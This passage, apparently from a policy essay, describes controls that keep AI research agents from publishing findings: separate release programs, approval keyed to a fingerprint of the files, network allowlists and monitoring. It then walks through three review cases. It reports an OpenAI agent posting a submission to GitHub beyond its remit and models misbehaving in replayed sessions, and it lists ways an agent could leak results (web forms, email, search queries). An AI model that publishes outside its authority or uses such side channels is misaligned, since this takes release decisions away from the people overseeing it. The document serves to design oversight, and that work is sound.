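The basic protection is to give the agent no publishing credentials. Jimenez and colleagues want explicit limits on what an agent is authorised to do, together with records that people can audit, for agents that trigger physical experiments. The same measures work for publication:

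- The agent saves its work in an internal store and has no login for any public site. Nobody leaves a logged-in browser or a personal key on the machine it uses.
- A separate release program holds the login. The agent cannot change that program or give it orders.
- The named person approves a particular fingerprint, using a key that the agent cannot reach.
- The release program calculates the fingerprint again and publishes the files only if the two match.

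The last two steps ensure that the approved version is the one released. If anyone changes even a comma after approval, the program blocks the release. This will annoy people who notice a typo on release day, so the named person should be able to approve a list of the changes without rereading the whole paper.

An agent without passwords may still be able to disclose a finding by filling in a web form, sending an email or asking an outside chatbot for help. Even a search query can reveal a result if it is specific enough. The agent's network access should therefore be limited to listed addresses, and for sensitive work the agent should search a copy of the literature held inside the organisation. These limits slow some research, and an agent without live web access may miss a recent paper it should cite.

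A monitor can catch some of what gets past these barriers. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which its model had misbehaved. It says the monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and missed only minor ones. That is encouraging, but OpenAI graded its own test and used sessions from problems it already knew about. A security team can also test the barriers directly by telling an agent to publish a harmless file and checking that the attempt fails.

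People can get around the procedure more easily than agents can, since anyone with a phone can announce a result. For example, a control on the agent's account would not have stopped Weil's post about the Erdős problems. Approval should therefore cover posts, interviews and talks as well as papers.

### Case 1: a failed replication on a small model

Suppose a published paper reports that a new training method raises a model's test score by three points. An agent trains five copies of a small model with the method and five without, and finds a difference of only half a point. It writes in its draft that the method does not work.

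The hazard reviewer needs only a few minutes, because the method is already public and the result describes a failure. The technical reviewer has more to do. If scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.4 to 3.4 points. That range includes the originally claimed three-point gain, so the experiment can't rule it out. With 20 copies of each kind and the same average difference, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.8, and the agent would have good evidence against a three-point gain on this model.

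Running the larger experiment before release is the better choice here. It costs little on a small model, the agent can probably finish the extra runs in a day or two, and readers who see "failed replication" may not read as far as the interval. Some reviewers might instead release the five-copy result immediately, under a title that calls it inconclusive, because failed replications seldom get published and another group could add its own runs. The case for waiting would be weaker if each run cost $50,000.

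The original researchers might object that a small model is not a fair test. They may have claimed a benefit only for large models, in which case the draft refutes a claim they never made. The technical reviewer should send them the draft and allow them perhaps two weeks to reply, but they should not be able to veto the release.

The named person can then release the finding with a title that mentions the size of the model. If the original paper came from the same company, its managers might prefer not to publish the new result. Embarrassment is not on the list of permitted reasons for blocking a release, so they would have to find an error or allow publication.

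### Case 2: a training method that improves both safety and capability

OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When OpenAI trained a model to remember them better, the model also stayed within its limits for longer. Better memory for instructions would also make a model more useful for almost any long task, including a harmful one.

Suppose an agent discovers a training method that lowers the share of long tasks in which a model breaks a rule from 8% to 4%, and raises the share it completes from 40% to 55%. The technical reviewer confirms both results on tasks the agent had never seen. The hazard reviewer then tests the trained model on dangerous work, such as breaking into a practice network, and finds that it is somewhat better at that too.

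The safety gain may be smaller than it looks. If people respond to the more capable model by giving it 3,000 long tasks instead of 1,000, the number of tasks with a broken rule rises from 80 to 120, even though the rate has halved.

A reviewer who favours publication could argue that other developers are already training models for long tasks and should have the safer method, and that publishing it would let outsiders look for cases where it fails. A reviewer who wants to withhold it could reply that the gain in capability is certain and immediate, while the gain in safety depends on how people use the model. Both positions are reasonable, and the decision depends largely on whether rival developers already have an equivalent method, which the reviewers may have to guess.

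The organisation can't rely on withdrawing a release later. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its agent had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the same public competition had already used the training method it described. Six record-setting entries, including one written by another company's AI agent, later cited the submission.

Since the hazard reviewer has raised a serious concern, the committee should decide. It might share the method with the safety teams of a few other developers, publish the tests but not the method, and schedule another review in three months. If the company is already using the method in its own products, the committee should also check that the delay improves safety and doesn't just protect the company's lead over its competitors.

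### Case 3: a flaw in widely used cryptographic software

In the last case, an agent testing a popular encryption library finds a bug that could let an attacker read protected messages. The procedure has to move much faster, and some steps change order.

The hazard filter pauses the run, and the hazard reviewer looks at the finding within hours. Staff restrict access to the agent's notes and logs, which now contain instructions for an attack. The technical reviewer reproduces the flaw on an isolated machine with test data, not on anyone's live system. A false report would waste the maintainers' time, but taking two weeks to be certain would leave users exposed.

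The next step is to tell the maintainers, and even a private message to them is an external release. Waiting for a monthly committee would do harm, so the organisation should have someone on duty who can approve a confidential report to a maintainer the same day. The committee can decide later about the public paper.

The reviewers may disagree about several parts of the plan:

- Whom to tell first. The maintainers can repair the library, but a government agency or a large internet company may be able to protect more people while they work. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.
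- How to describe the repair. The library's code is public, so attackers can study the corrected version and work out what was wrong. A vague description may gain a few days, but it also gives users less reason to install the update quickly.
- Whether to publish a working attack afterwards. It would help defenders test their systems, and it would help attackers reach everyone who has not updated.

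If the maintainers never answer, coordinated disclosure normally lets the finder publish after a deadline. This is consistent with the rule that silence never counts as consent, because the rule concerns the organisation's own approval and the maintainers don't have to give theirs. When the deadline arrives, the named person has to make a new decision about whether to publish, using whatever the organisation has learned about attacks and how many users remain exposed. The agent must not have a timer that publishes the details automatically, because the person who set it could not have known what the situation would be at the deadline.

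After publication, the person responsible for corrections keeps the case open. Someone may report that the fix was incomplete or that another library has the same mistake, and that report has to reach a person who can act on it the same day.
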